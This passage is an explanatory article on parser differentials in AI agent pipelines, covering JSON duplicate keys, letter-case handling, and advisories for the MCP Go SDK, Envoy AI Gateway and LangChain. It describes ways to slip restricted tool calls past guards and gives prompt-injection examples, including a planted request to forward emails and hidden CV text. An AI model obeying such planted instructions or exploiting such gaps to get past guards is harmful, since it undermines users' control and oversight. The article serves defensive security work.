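# When language models and parsers read the same data differently

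## Two kinds of reader for the same data

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. The data it works on, such as an email, a web page or a database record, has more than one reader. Parsers are code that applies fixed rules to either turn text into a data structure or reject it. The language model reads the same data as text, and a person may see another version on a screen. These readings usually match closely enough that nobody notices there is more than one.

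A parser differential occurs when two readers interpret the same input as having different structure or values. The term comes from computer security, where both readers were parsers. These differences cause trouble because, as Ali and Smith explain in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, developers expect every parser for a format to interpret an input identically, and they write the rest of their code as if differences did not exist or did not matter. Agents rely more heavily on that assumption because one of the readers is now a language model instead of a parser.

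### A booking, from inbox to calendar

A guesthouse booking is a harmless example. Ana Ruiz has reserved a room at the Harbour Guesthouse in Cornwall, which emails her a confirmation giving her arrival date as 03/04/2027 and her stay as two nights. She has asked her mail agent to put bookings in her calendar.

The message reaches her mail service as one long text. At the top are the headers, lines that each consist of a field name, a colon and a value, for example `From: "Harbour Guesthouse, Bookings" <stay@harbour.example>`. Resnick (2024), in *Internet Message Format*, sets out their syntax, in a revision that IESG's *Protocol Action* announces as an approved Internet Standard. Code parses these lines. It splits each one at the first colon and, in the From line, separates the display name from the address. (Whether the address is genuine is a matter for sender authentication, a different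 mechanism.)

The body follows the headers, and in this message it contains the guesthouse's confirmation twice, once in plain text and once in HTML. HTML is markup, which is text with tags in angle brackets that label words as a heading, a table cell or a link. Freed and Borenstein (1996), in *Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME) Part Two*, defined this arrangement so that a message could look good in a capable mail program and stay legible in an old one. The sender puts the plainest version first and the richest last, and the receiving program displays the last version it can handle. Ana's mail program has a renderer, the code that turns markup into what a person sees on a screen. It displays the HTML version with a logo and a small table of dates, and this is the human view.

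The model in Ana's agent works from text supplied by an extractor, which is code that turns a web page, email or document into plain text. The extractor might strip the tags out of the HTML or pass on the plain version unchanged, and Ana doesn't see the text in either case.

The model receives that text along with Ana's request and a list of tools. It answers with a tool call, which requests an action by giving a tool name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model itself runs nothing; other code performs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the loop into five steps. The application sends a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs code with its arguments, sends back the output, and receives a final reply or more calls.

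Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format for structured data. Ana's might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Harbour Guesthouse",
    "start": "03/04/2027",
    "nights": 2,
    "note": "Room \"Gull\", breakfast included"
  }
}
```

Curly brackets enclose an object, which is a collection of keys and values. The value of `nights` is a number, `title` is a string, and `arguments` is another object, so structures can nest. The backslashes around *Gull* are escapes, which mark the quotation marks as part of the text. Without a backslash, a quotation mark would end the string. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) also allows any character to be written as a numeric code, so two strings can look different in the file but be equal once a parser has read them. Bray warns that programs that compare such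 strings with the escapes still in place may wrongly find them unequal.

Many agents send such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for exchanging JSON messages between agents and tools. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026), a catalogue of 2,297 code repositories, sorts the software into clients, which make requests; servers, which offer tools; and gateways, which translate or relay the traffic. Each tool comes with a schema, which describes the fields a piece of data may contain and their types. The calendar's schema might specify a string in `start` and an integer in `nights`.

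Before a tool call runs, a guard, which can be a program or a person, allows or refuses it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, requires servers to validate all inputs. It also recommends that clients show the inputs to the user before the call and that a person always be able to deny it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 77.2% of applications have an explicit way to enable or disable servers or tools. These controls are coarser, since they can turn the calendar tool off but do not check the date in a particular call.

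Ana's guard is a short program that allows entries in her own calendar and asks her about any call that names a shared one. It allows this call. The executor, the program that carries out tool calls, creates the event, and a log records it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Logging also involves a choice of reading, because a log can store the call as the model wrote it or the values that the executor took from it.

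### Rules and predictions

Bray describes a JSON text as a sequence of tokens: brackets, colons, commas, strings, numbers and the words true, false and null. A parser works through them in order, and the grammar limits which tokens can come next. For example, a colon must follow a key. If the last bracket is missing from the tool call, an ordinary parser returns an error and no structure. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel specification from TC39, the committee behind JavaScript, states that a processor should not accept text that breaks the grammar. But Bray lets parsers accept extensions, which is one of several ways formats allow more than one reading. Whether or not a parser accepts extensions, its output follows from rules that someone wrote in code.

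A language model also receives tokens, but of a different kind. They are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a word together with a space, and they need not line up with the units of a grammar. A grammatical unit may be split between two tokens, or a grammatical boundary may fall inside one token. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which develops a way to hold a model's output to a grammar, lists this mismatch as a limitation.

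From the text so far, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual formula, the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

Here K is the size of the vocabulary and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the high-scoring tokens dominate. Powers of e are always above zero and the probabilities add up to one, so there is always a next token, whatever came before. A missing bracket in the input shifts the probabilities but doesn't stop the model. The model may well reply that the data looks broken, but it predicts that reply token by token like any other, and no rule guarantees it.

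Developers can constrain a model's output. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, reliably makes a tool call match its schema, but it doesn't ensure that two nights was the right number to take from the email.

### Where the readings part

In the earlier arrival date example, a guesthouse in Cornwall writes 03/04/2027 to mean 3 April, and a model that has the rest of the message will probably read it that way. The model copies the date into the call unchanged. If the calendar's code expects the month first, it puts the event on 4 March. The schema doesn't catch the error because it requires only a string. In a disagreement of model against code like this one, the model and a parser take different values, or a different structure, from the same characters.

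Such disagreements can cause large losses of data without being dangerous. In one phase of *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the parser accepted only replies that consisted of a single JSON value. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote some prose before the JSON. This was true of all 309 of its invalid replies, and a looser parser that extracted the text from the first opening bracket to the last closing one would have accepted 308 of them. The strict rule invalidated 138 agents and removed all 50 of the model's test worlds from the results. An earlier phase, which used the looser parser and different prompts, had lost none.

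The choice of parser does not always matter so much. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) compared a strict parser, which accepted one label for the model's decision, with a looser one that accepted six more. Both parsers could not read the same 2.2% of 3,448 replies from 12 frontier models. For one specially trained model, which had switched to an equivalent label, the strict parser could not read 13.2% of replies and the looser one could not read 0.5%.

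Two programs can also read the same data differently, even when the model reads it correctly. This can happen before the data reaches the model. The guesthouse's display name has a comma inside quotation marks, so careful code finds one sender, while code that splits at every comma finds two. It can also happen after the model writes a tool call, between the guard that checks the call and the executor that runs it. Suppose `create_event` has an optional calendar field that defaults to the calendar Ana shares with colleagues, and the model leaves the field out. A guard that treats a missing field as blank finds no shared calendar and allows the call. The executor then fills in the default, and Ana's colleagues learn about her trip.

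*VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write programs to check agents' work, includes a real mistake of this sort. A DNA-analysis tool had an optional field for the mutation type, with insertion as the default. One model's checker treated the omitted field as an empty string and so marked a correct call as wrong. This error made the checker too strict, whereas Ana's guard was too lax. Ali and Smith call such cases semantic, meaning that both programs can build the same tree of keys and values but attach different meanings to it. OpenAI's strict mode avoids this particular problem by making every field compulsory, with null allowed for absent values, but the guard and the executor must still interpret null the same way.

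Copying data creates another way for programs to read it differently. An MCP server can mark an argument for copying into the headers of a web request, so that proxies and firewalls can route the call without parsing its body. One program then acts on the copy while another acts on the original.

Now suppose Ana extends her stay. The guesthouse's booking system changes the HTML version of its confirmation to three nights and leaves the plain-text version at two. Ana sees three nights, but the extractor passes the plain-text version to the model, so the calendar entry is one night short. The model's input differs from what Ana sees, yet no program has broken a rule and the guard flags nothing.

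Ordinary senders produce such mismatches by accident. On the mailing list of NANOG (2019), a forum for network operators, one user complained about emails whose HTML and plain-text versions were inconsistent. Another recalled an objection raised while MIME was being designed, that one version is unnecessary if the two mean the same thing, and deficient or even misleading if they don't. A third replied that this wrongly assumes every recipient can read both formats.

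*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) defines the problem more precisely for PDF files, and its definitions also apply to email. Extracted text is sound if it contains no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts. It is complete if it includes every visible claim whose absence would change the outcome of the task. The two nights in Ana's case make the extracted text unsound. If an extractor dropped the cancellation deadline from the table, the text would be incomplete, at least for a user who had asked for a reminder to cancel in time.

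### The difference from prompt injection

Prompt injection means instructions planted in data that a model reads. David C attributes it to developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content and then relying on a boundary between the two that the model does not enforce. For example, the confirmation could end with a request, in ordinary visible type, for any AI assistant to forward the guest's other travel emails. The renderer, the extractor and the model all receive the same sentence in the same place, and Ana can read it too. Their readings match in structure and values, and the only danger is that the model will act on the request.

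The booking mishaps are different. The date mix-up involved no instruction to obey. When the calendar field was missing, the model wrote a valid call, and two programs without a language model could have reached the same result. The stale plain version misled the model with only an outdated fact. Liu and Ming likewise used false claims rather than commands in their test documents, and they did not study whether a model obeys planted instructions.

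An attacker can combine a parser differential with a prompt injection. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The model reads text that the recruiter can't see, and that text is an injection. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different fixes. Developers can fix a parser differential by changing one of the programs, or by having both accept only a canonical form, a single agreed way to write a piece of data so that every parser reads it alike. No canonical form would stop a model from acting on the visible line at the foot of Ana's email, and David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

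### Kinds of evidence

Tests that give one input to many parsers show which disagreements are possible, and theory helps explain why they persist, but neither shows how often a working agent encounters an input that parsers disagree on. Security advisories confirm that a particular product had a fault and usually describe the fix. Because they depend on someone looking for faults, their number reflects attention as well as risk. Unlike parser tests, reports on email assistants can follow a single message through a whole product, from inbox to action.

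Experiments let researchers vary the document or the format while keeping everything else constant. They yield rates, and sometimes causes, but only for the inputs and models the researchers picked, and the models change within months. Measurements of agent software in ordinary use come closest to a base rate. They can also pick up mundane failures that nobody would report as a vulnerability, such as 309 replies with prose before the JSON.

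## Why conventional parsers disagree, in theory and in tests

Parsers follow fixed rules, but the rules leave some questions open, and programmers answer them differently. In JSON, for example, the same key can appear twice in an object. Bray writes that the names, or keys, in an object "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that programmers may set aside for a good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. An object with a repeated key is therefore still valid JSON, but Bray warns that what a program will do with it is unpredictable.

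### One order, two numbers of seats

Suppose Ana orders theatre tickets for her trip. She asks for two seats, then changes the number to four, and a carelessly written program adds the new number to the order without removing the old one:

```json
{
  "show": "The Tempest",
  "seats": 2,
  "seats": 4
}
```

A parser that keeps the first value finds two seats, and one that keeps the last value finds four. A parser that rejects repeated keys returns an error instead of an order. If the theatre's payment program keeps the first value and its seating program keeps the last, Ana pays for two seats and gets four.

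Most parsers keep the last value of a duplicate key. Bray also mentions parsers that report an error and parsers that return every pair, but not those that keep the first value. The MySQL database kept the first value until 2017, when Hatlen, in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked for a change. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers*, a 2025 article from the security company Trail of Bits, cites a test by another company, Bishop Fox, in which seven of 49 parsers kept the first value. None of the seven was the most common parser in its programming language.

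Sometimes the way a parser handles repeated keys is a side effect of how its programmer stored the data. Ali and Smith give an example from Android, whose app packages are ZIP archives, a format that allows two files with the same name. One of Android's parsers stored file names in a table where a new entry replaced the old one, and another used a table that returned the first match. As a result, Android could check the signature on one file and install the other. Momot, Bratus and colleagues note in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* that the eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

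The people behind JSON knew about repeated keys. Bray's *JSON Lesson* (2013), a blog post, compared three definitions of the format. The json.org definition did not mention repeats, the internet standard of the time discouraged them, and the JavaScript specification let later values overwrite earlier ones. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) wrote that in a perfect world the standard's SHOULD would become MUST, "but we can't". He suggested that parsers should reject repeated keys and that any parser that accepted them would have to keep the last value, but the 2017 standard contains neither rule.

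It is also unclear whether a parser may reject Ana's order. Bray requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar, as Ana's order does, but the parallel specification from TC39 lets a processor further restrict the texts it handles. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported that the two documents contradict each other on unique names, and a reviewer rejected the report the next day. The documents share a grammar, but Bray acknowledges that TC39's specification permits practices that his internet standard advises against.

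### Numbers, letter case and escapes

Parsers may also limit the size and precision of numbers. Many store them in a 64-bit format with 53 bits of precision, so they reliably agree on whole numbers only up to 2^53 − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. Beyond that, some neighbouring whole numbers share a representation, so a long ticket number can turn into the one next to it. Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, give the example of 12345678901234567, which one parser may keep exactly, another may round, and a third may cut down to fit 32 bits.

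Letter case causes trouble mainly in Go, a programming language common in web services. Most parsers treat `seats` and `Seats` as different keys. Go's standard JSON parser accepts either for a field named `seats`, and if both are present, it keeps the last one. Trail of Bits points out that this contradicts Go's documentation, which says the parser prefers an exact match.

Escapes can also stand for no character. Many emoji need a pair of numeric codes when a program writes them as escapes, and neither code stands for a character by itself. Bray reports that a library has cut strings between the two codes. Programs that receive the leftover half may disagree about the string's length or even crash.

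### When a proof of agreement is possible

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats such disagreements as a problem about formal languages. A parser's language is the set of all texts it accepts, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates those texts. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe a program that encodes a message M as text, E(M), and a second program that decodes it, giving D(E(M)). The programs disagree when

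D(E(M)) ≠ M

Ideally, developers would prove in advance that no such message exists. Whether they can depends partly on the grammar. Regular grammars are the simplest, and a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize their texts. Context-free grammars add nesting, such as an object inside an object. Recognizing their texts requires a stack, a memory that stores each opening bracket until the machine reads the matching closing one. A context-free language is deterministic if the machine never has to guess which rule applies. Some more complex languages require a general-purpose computer.

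A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct yes-or-no answer. Whether two grammars generate the same language is decidable for regular and deterministic context-free grammars. No procedure can answer this in every case for nondeterministic context-free grammars or anything more powerful. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep formats simple enough for the question to be decidable.

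They apply the same reasoning to security monitors, which inspect a program's input for attacks. A monitor helps only if it interprets the input as the program does. Adding one replaces the problem of recognizing bad input with the problem of showing that two programs interpret input the same way, which may be just as hard. The same problem arises with an agent's guard and executor.

Momot and colleagues list JSON among the formats that can stay within the deterministic context-free class, as long as they avoid complex inner dependencies. A ban on repeated keys is such a dependency, because the parser has to compare each key with all the earlier ones. No deterministic context-free grammar can express that rule for keys of any length. JSON's grammar is simple partly because it allows repeated keys, such as the second `seats`.

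Ali and Smith point out that the classic results concern weak equivalence, which means that two grammars generate the same texts. But parser differentials call for strong equivalence, which also requires the same parse tree for each text, so that its parts are grouped in the same way. Surprisingly, strong equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars, even nondeterministic ones. The method puts a pair of brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so that the brackets show each text's parse tree, and then checks whether the two bracketed grammars generate the same texts.

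Even this check would miss the problem with Ana's order, because two parsers can build the same tree, with both `seats` pairs in it, and differ only when they copy the pairs into a table. Real parsers also rarely come with a grammar to compare. Ali and Smith describe programs that scatter their parsing throughout the code, and one that searched its input for a keyword with the command-line tool grep.

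### Correct alone, wrong together

A programmer who examined the theatre's two programs separately would find no fault in either, because both parsers follow the standard and both programs can pass all their own tests. The mistake is assuming that the parsers agree. Ordinary orders never expose this mistake because they contain only one `seats` key.

In 2017 a disagreement of this kind had serious consequences for CouchDB, a database that used one JSON parser written in Erlang and another in JavaScript. If a new user's record listed the user's roles twice, the code that approved the record used the last list, but the code that later granted permissions used the first, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. Möller and colleagues cite the flaw, CVE-2017-12635, as one that let attackers run their own code on the server, which they could do by combining it with a second flaw. The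 developers fixed the disagreement by making the Erlang parser keep the last value too.

Ali and Smith sort 18 examples of parser differentials by root cause, and some have more than one.

| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Programming bug | An Android parser misread a large length as a negative number and looked for the data in the wrong place. |
| Ambiguous delimiter | Internet Explorer stopped at a special character when displaying a web address, but read past it when fetching the page. |
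| Higher-order differential | A disagreement about character encoding led Zoom's server to see one XML message where the receiving app saw two. |
| Different canonical forms | Two web servers simplified the same address in different ways. |
| Ignored semantics | A GitLab proxy ignored a header that changed the type of request for the server behind it. |
| Ambiguous semantics | JSON parsers choose different values for a repeated key. |
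| Human interaction | A PDF reader's warning included a file name that looked like part of the warning. |
| Ambiguous specification | Email programs disagree about whether the host name in an address may contain an underscore. |

They chose cases whose cause was clear from public information, so the list doesn't show how common each cause is.

The taxonomy from Momot and colleagues instead describes weaknesses that code reviewers can look for. Two of its seven categories, incomplete specifications and differing interpretations, fit Ana's order. A third is shotgun parsing, in which programmers scatter checks through code that is already acting on the data. The other four are needlessly powerful input code, overly complex input languages, fields that serve two purposes, and permissive processing of invalid input.

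The same researchers reviewed 47 vulnerabilities from 2015 and 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They judged that avoiding these weaknesses would have prevented 35 of the vulnerabilities. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing, 11 to permissive processing and none to an overly complex language. These are retrospective judgments by advocates of LangSec, but they suggest that everyday coding habits caused more of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities than theoretical limits on what can be proved.

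### Testing 22 parsers against one another

Differential testing gives several programs the same input and compares their outputs, so it doesn't need a grammar. Möller and colleagues built Crossy to do this for 22 popular JSON parsers written in C, C++, Rust, Java and Python. Crossy started from 566 files that parser developers use for their own tests. It altered them repeatedly, favouring variants that reached new combinations of code across the parsers. The main run lasted 24 hours, with 96 copies in parallel.

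Each parser stores data in its own way, so Crossy had each one write its parsed data as JSON for comparison. These outputs can still differ in harmless ways, such as the order of their keys. Passing them all through a single additional parser would remove such differences, but that parser's own mistakes would then affect every comparison.

The researchers used a vote instead. If p_j(x) is what parser j writes after reading input x, a normalizing parser p reads that output and writes it again:

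y_j = p(p_j(x))

If the y_j are not all identical, p reports a disagreement. Crossy records the disagreement only if more than half of the normalizing parsers report one. Using all 22 parsers as normalizers would have been slow, so the researchers chose three whose majority matched that of the full set throughout an eight-hour trial. To save more time, Crossy first checks each input with one of the three and uses all three only if that one reports a disagreement.

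In the run, 29,266 distinct inputs caused disagreement. A single fault can account for many of these inputs, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. Most pairs of parsers differed in at least one class. Only two groups agreed completely among themselves: eight parsers written in C, C++ and Java, and the pair used in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Parsers written in the same programming language were no more compatible than parsers written in different ones.

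Some differences were deliberate. Google's gson parser drops any key whose value is null, as its documentation explains. A later program may then fill in a default, much as Ana's calendar did. The parser cJSON cuts a string short at a null character, so a guard that used it could miss the text after it. Frozen, a parser for small devices, had a more serious fault. Certain unusual key names made it move nested data into the surrounding object, which an attacker could exploit to change other values there. The researchers reported this as a vulnerability.

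Crossy searched specifically for disagreements, so its total doesn't measure how often parsers disagree. It also compared rewritten JSON, so some of the faults are in the code that writes the data. None of the eight classes covers repeated keys, so the Bishop Fox test is more informative about those.

Trail of Bits compared parsers in the Go programming language for JSON, XML and YAML, a format common in configuration files. Go's standard JSON and XML parsers keep the last value when a key is repeated, while the YAML parser it examined returns an error. Only the JSON parser ignores letter case, and only the XML parser skips unrelated text before and after the data. The company built a file that all three parsers accept, but each reads a different value for the same field.

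The article reports differentials of this kind in client systems where one service checked a request and another carried it out. An auditor selected these cases, and the article gives no count of systems without the problem. A new version of Go's JSON parser, still a proposal when the article appeared, rejects repeated keys and matches letter case exactly. Existing programs would have to switch to it to benefit.

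### Tolerant or strict

Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers to be strict about what they send and liberal about what they accept. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, review this advice for the Internet Architecture Board, a body that oversees internet standards. They see good reasons for tolerance. Every specification has gaps, and getting a protocol into use matters more than perfecting it, especially early on. Some devices rarely or never receive updates, so other programs have to handle their errors.

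Strict rules can also be too disruptive to follow. Internet routers exchange messages about available routes, and their standard once required them to reset a connection after an invalid message. Many networks instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted that practice, with precise rules for each type of error.

The main argument against tolerance is that it makes mistakes permanent. Once enough programs accept a faulty message, its senders have little reason to correct it, and new programs have to accept it too. Thomson and Schinazi's "Maintaining Robust Protocols" describes servers that closed an encrypted connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty field. These servers were so common that clients had to work around the bug. An early, visible error would have given the servers' developers a reason to fix it. The Internet Architecture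 Board approved the document with broad but not unanimous support, because some people doubted that its advice applied everywhere.

Sassaman and colleagues are more critical of Postel's advice, arguing that it helps systems work together but makes parsing less consistent, and therefore less secure. Momot and colleagues want programs to define exactly what input they accept and to reject everything else without trying to repair it.

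For parser differentials, agreement matters more than strictness. If every parser kept the last value, Ana would pay for four seats and get four. Making only one program strict can cause problems too, as Ali and Smith note. If the payment program rejected her order and the seating program accepted it, she would have four unpaid seats. Still, developers often can't make every parser agree, and then rejection at least produces an error that someone can notice, though it also loses work, as in the shared-memory experiment.

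Möller and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which would settle how parsers should behave, but some parsers might still not follow it. Seven of the 22 parsers accepted raw control characters inside strings, which the current standard already forbids.

### What carries over to a language model

LangSec proofs compare grammars, but nobody has written down a grammar for how a language model reads. A model accepts every text in the sense that it produces a next token whatever the input, but we can't predict from this which value it will take from a particular text. It also doesn't normally produce a parse tree that we could compare with a parser's.

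If a model has a limit on its input and no randomness, a researcher could in principle try every possible text, so undecidability isn't strictly the obstacle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. Momot and colleagues similarly note that ordinary computers have finite memory, which makes some undecidable questions decidable in principle, though often not in practice.

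Differential testing carries over better, because it needs only inputs and outputs. A researcher can give Ana's order to a parser and a model and compare the number of seats each reports. But some of Crossy's methods would have to change. Crossy relies on a parser always giving the same result for the same input, whereas a model that samples its tokens might report two seats on one run and four on the next. The answer may also depend on whether the researcher asks for the number of seats or for a copy of the order. Crossy also finds promising inputs by tracking which parts of a parser's code they reach, but a model runs largely the same code for any input.

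Ali and Smith count people as readers, so the root causes they identify already allow for a reader without a grammar. The PDF warning in their example was ungrammatical, and they suggest that readers mentally corrected it. A model might similarly guess that Ana's second number replaced the first. The guess would match what she wanted, but it would still create a parser differential if the theatre's program kept the first value.

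Rejecting repeated keys also works for models, because if a strict parser checks the order first, the model never has to choose between two and four. The check would not help with an ambiguous value such as Ana's arrival date.

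## Security advisories about JSON in agent software

Agent software usually relies on general-purpose JSON parsers, so it inherits the differences in how they read the same data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three open-source projects for building or connecting agents published security advisories about data that two pieces of code could read differently. Many of these public notices have a CVE number, from a shared catalogue of software flaws, and those on the code-hosting site GitHub have a GHSA number.

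All of these disagreements are between pieces of ordinary code. None arose because a language model read a message differently from a parser, although in the LangChain case a model can write the data that the code later misreads.

### Letter case in the MCP Go SDK

The MCP Go SDK is a library for building MCP clients and servers in Go. It used Go's standard JSON parser, which ignores letter case in keys. But MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a specification for sending requests between programs, which defines exact field names. *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the SDK's behaviour as a violation of that specification and lists every version before 1.3.1 as affected.

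The maintainers' advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), adds that the parser treated two unusual Unicode characters as a plain *s* and *k*. The maintainers saw two possible consequences. First, a proxy or policy program that looked for exact field names might have missed a message that the SDK would accept. Suppose a guard in front of Ana's calendar server blocks requests to delete events but passes anything it doesn't recognize. If a deletion request had unusual capitals in a field name, the guard would let it through and the server would delete the event.

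Second, the TypeScript and Python versions of the SDK do distinguish letter case and would reject the same message. A company that tested its guard with a Python server could wrongly conclude that a Go server was safe too.

An attacker would need to control a program at one end of the connection. Controlling the model would often not be enough, because in a typical agent the model supplies the tool name and arguments, while client code writes the protocol's field names.

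Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported the flaw. The maintainers fixed it by replacing Go's standard parser with a case-sensitive decoder from another open-source project. As a workaround, the software company Red Hat suggests enforcing exact letter case before processing a message, or having proxies block messages that break the rule.

Red Hat's advice appears in MITRE's catalogue record, *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), where the company also lists 11 packages in four of its products as affected. One product is a toolkit for migrating virtual machines, so the flaw affects software that few people would think of as an agent. In the same record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation as "none" on 26 February 2026.

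### A new irregularity in the replacement

Three weeks later, the maintainers published a second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026). The replacement decoder handled letter case correctly, but it ignored a null character, normally invisible, at the end of a key. It therefore treated two keys that differed only by that character as the same key. Because the decoder kept the last value, the second key could override the first and change the intended message.

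Lacerenza reported this flaw too, and the maintainers listed the same two consequences as before. They sent a fix to the decoder's project, which released it in version 0.5.4, and the SDK adopted that release in version 1.4.1. The advisory mentions no attacks. It lists every earlier version of the SDK as affected, although its description implies that the problem began in 1.3.1, which introduced the new decoder.

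The first fix stopped the SDK from confusing capital and small letters, as the maintainers intended. But the fix replaced the decoder, which also controls many other behaviors, including which characters count as part of a key, and any of these could change. A fix can therefore replace one disagreement with another. Tests by Möller and colleagues suggest that this risk is general, because most pairs of parsers they compared differed in at least one way.

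Before the release, the maintainers could have run a differential test, giving the new decoder and the TypeScript and Python SDKs the same large set of unusual messages. The test would have caught this flaw only if some messages had keys with trailing null characters.

### A gateway that rewrote messages

Another possible safeguard is a program that parses every message and forwards a copy in canonical form, so that the next program has nothing ambiguous to interpret. This works only if the first program reads the original correctly. Envoy AI Gateway, which routes requests from applications to model providers and MCP servers, sometimes misread the original messages.

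GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a parser differential in all versions before 0.6.0. If a message contained both a standard field and a variant with different capitalization, the gateway could take the variant's value, write it under the standard name and send the new message on. A guard placed before the gateway might approve a call to one tool while the MCP server received a valid call to another. The guard and the server would disagree even if they used identical strict parsers, because the gateway had changed the message between them.

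Doyensec's researchers demonstrated this in a test setup, with logs dated 11 February 2026. Their guard blocked an open request for a restricted tool but approved a disguised one, and the server ran the tool. The full advisory, available as GCVE's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026), reports that requests for stored prompts and other resources had the same weakness. It reports no attack outside the test.

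The danger was mainly to systems with a separate guard in front of the gateway. Envoy AI Gateway can also enforce its own access rules. The code in the advisory suggests that the gateway applies these rules to values it has already parsed, so the values it checks should match those it forwards.

The gateway had two case-insensitive parsers, one in the MCP Go SDK and one in sonic, a fast JSON library. In January 2026, the developers announced in the version 0.5.0 release notes (Envoy AI Gateway, 2026) that they were moving to sonic to reduce delays. The move probably didn't create the flaw, since Go's standard parser also ignores letter case and the advisory covers earlier versions too. But it meant that updating the SDK alone would not have fixed the flaw.

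Version 0.6.0 came out on 5 May, almost ten weeks after the first SDK advisory. It made the gateway's JSON handling case-sensitive and adopted version 1.4.1 of the SDK. In the release notes, Envoy AI Gateway (2026) listed the letter-case change among ordinary bug fixes. It said the old behaviour had caused occasional errors with some model providers and didn't mention security. GitHub published the advisory two weeks later, and until then an operator who read only the notes would have had little reason to upgrade quickly.

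Doyensec also recommended rejecting unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves, and forwarding the original text unless the gateway needs to change it. Forwarding the original would let a strict guard and a strict server read the message the same way even if the gateway between them misread it, but it would not protect a server whose own parser was lax.

### Data that LangChain loaded as objects

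LangChain is a framework for building agents and other applications that use language models. When LangChain saves one of its objects, such as a chat message, it writes JSON with a reserved key that marks the data as a LangChain object. The loading code looks for this key and rebuilds the object. CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in this saving and loading process, and it did not require two JSON parsers to disagree.

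Ordinary data can contain the same key, so the saving code has to escape it, as it would a quotation mark inside a string. LangChain's saving code didn't, so the loading code treated user-controlled data as a legitimate LangChain object, according to NVD. This is a semantic differential in Ali and Smith's sense, because the two pieces of code differ only in the meaning they assign to the data.

The maintainers described the consequences in an advisory, which the security company Corgea republished as *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*. An attacker could obtain secrets, such as passwords and access keys stored in a program's environment settings, if the loading code had permission to read them, which it did by default. An attacker could also create objects from an approved list with settings of their choice, and some of those objects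 could make network requests or work with files as soon as they were created.

The researcher who found the flaw, writing for the security company Cyata (2025), adds that an attacker might be able to run code if an application later used a template it had loaded. The researcher found no way to run code through loading alone.

According to the maintainers, the most common attack route was through extra fields attached to a model's response. A prompt injection could influence what the model put in those fields, which LangChain might then save and reload while streaming the response. The model's reading matters here because the model has to act on the planted instructions, but the parser differential occurs later, between the code that saves the response and the code that loads it. An attacker could also supply the data directly, without using a model.

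The flaw affected versions before 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.5. The maintainers added the missing escape. They also narrowed the list of objects the loading code could create, turned off its access to secrets by default and blocked a type of template that can run code. These restrictions limit the damage if data gets past the escape again, but they require some existing applications to change their settings.

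OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records a similar fix to LangChain's JavaScript version. The Cyata researcher had been examining the loading code, but the fault was in the saving code. The researcher thinks it went unnoticed for two and a half years partly because missing code is hard to spot.

In May 2026 the maintainers fixed another flaw that let data avoid the escape. Their advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), also covers older features that still let the loading code create too many kinds of object. An attacker could use these features to plant a false message in a stored conversation, and the application might later pass it to the model as genuine. The model could be misled even if it read the message correctly, because the code had already loaded data as part of the conversation.

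The corrected versions are 1.3.3 and 0.3.85. The maintainers consider an application unlikely to be at risk if it first reduces incoming data to a fixed schema, for example by turning a user's message into a plain string.

### Severity, categories and known attacks

Organizations can give the same flaw different severity scores on the 0-to-10 scale. GitHub gave the first Go SDK flaw 7.0, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) gives it 9.1 and rates it critical, the highest band.

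GitHub and GitLab used different editions of the scoring system. GitHub also assumed no direct harm to the system running the SDK but serious harm to other systems, while GitLab assumed serious harm to the system running the SDK. A parser differential is hard to score this way because the damage depends on which other programs are involved.

| Flaw | Severity | Category of weakness | Known exploitation |
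|---|---|---|---|
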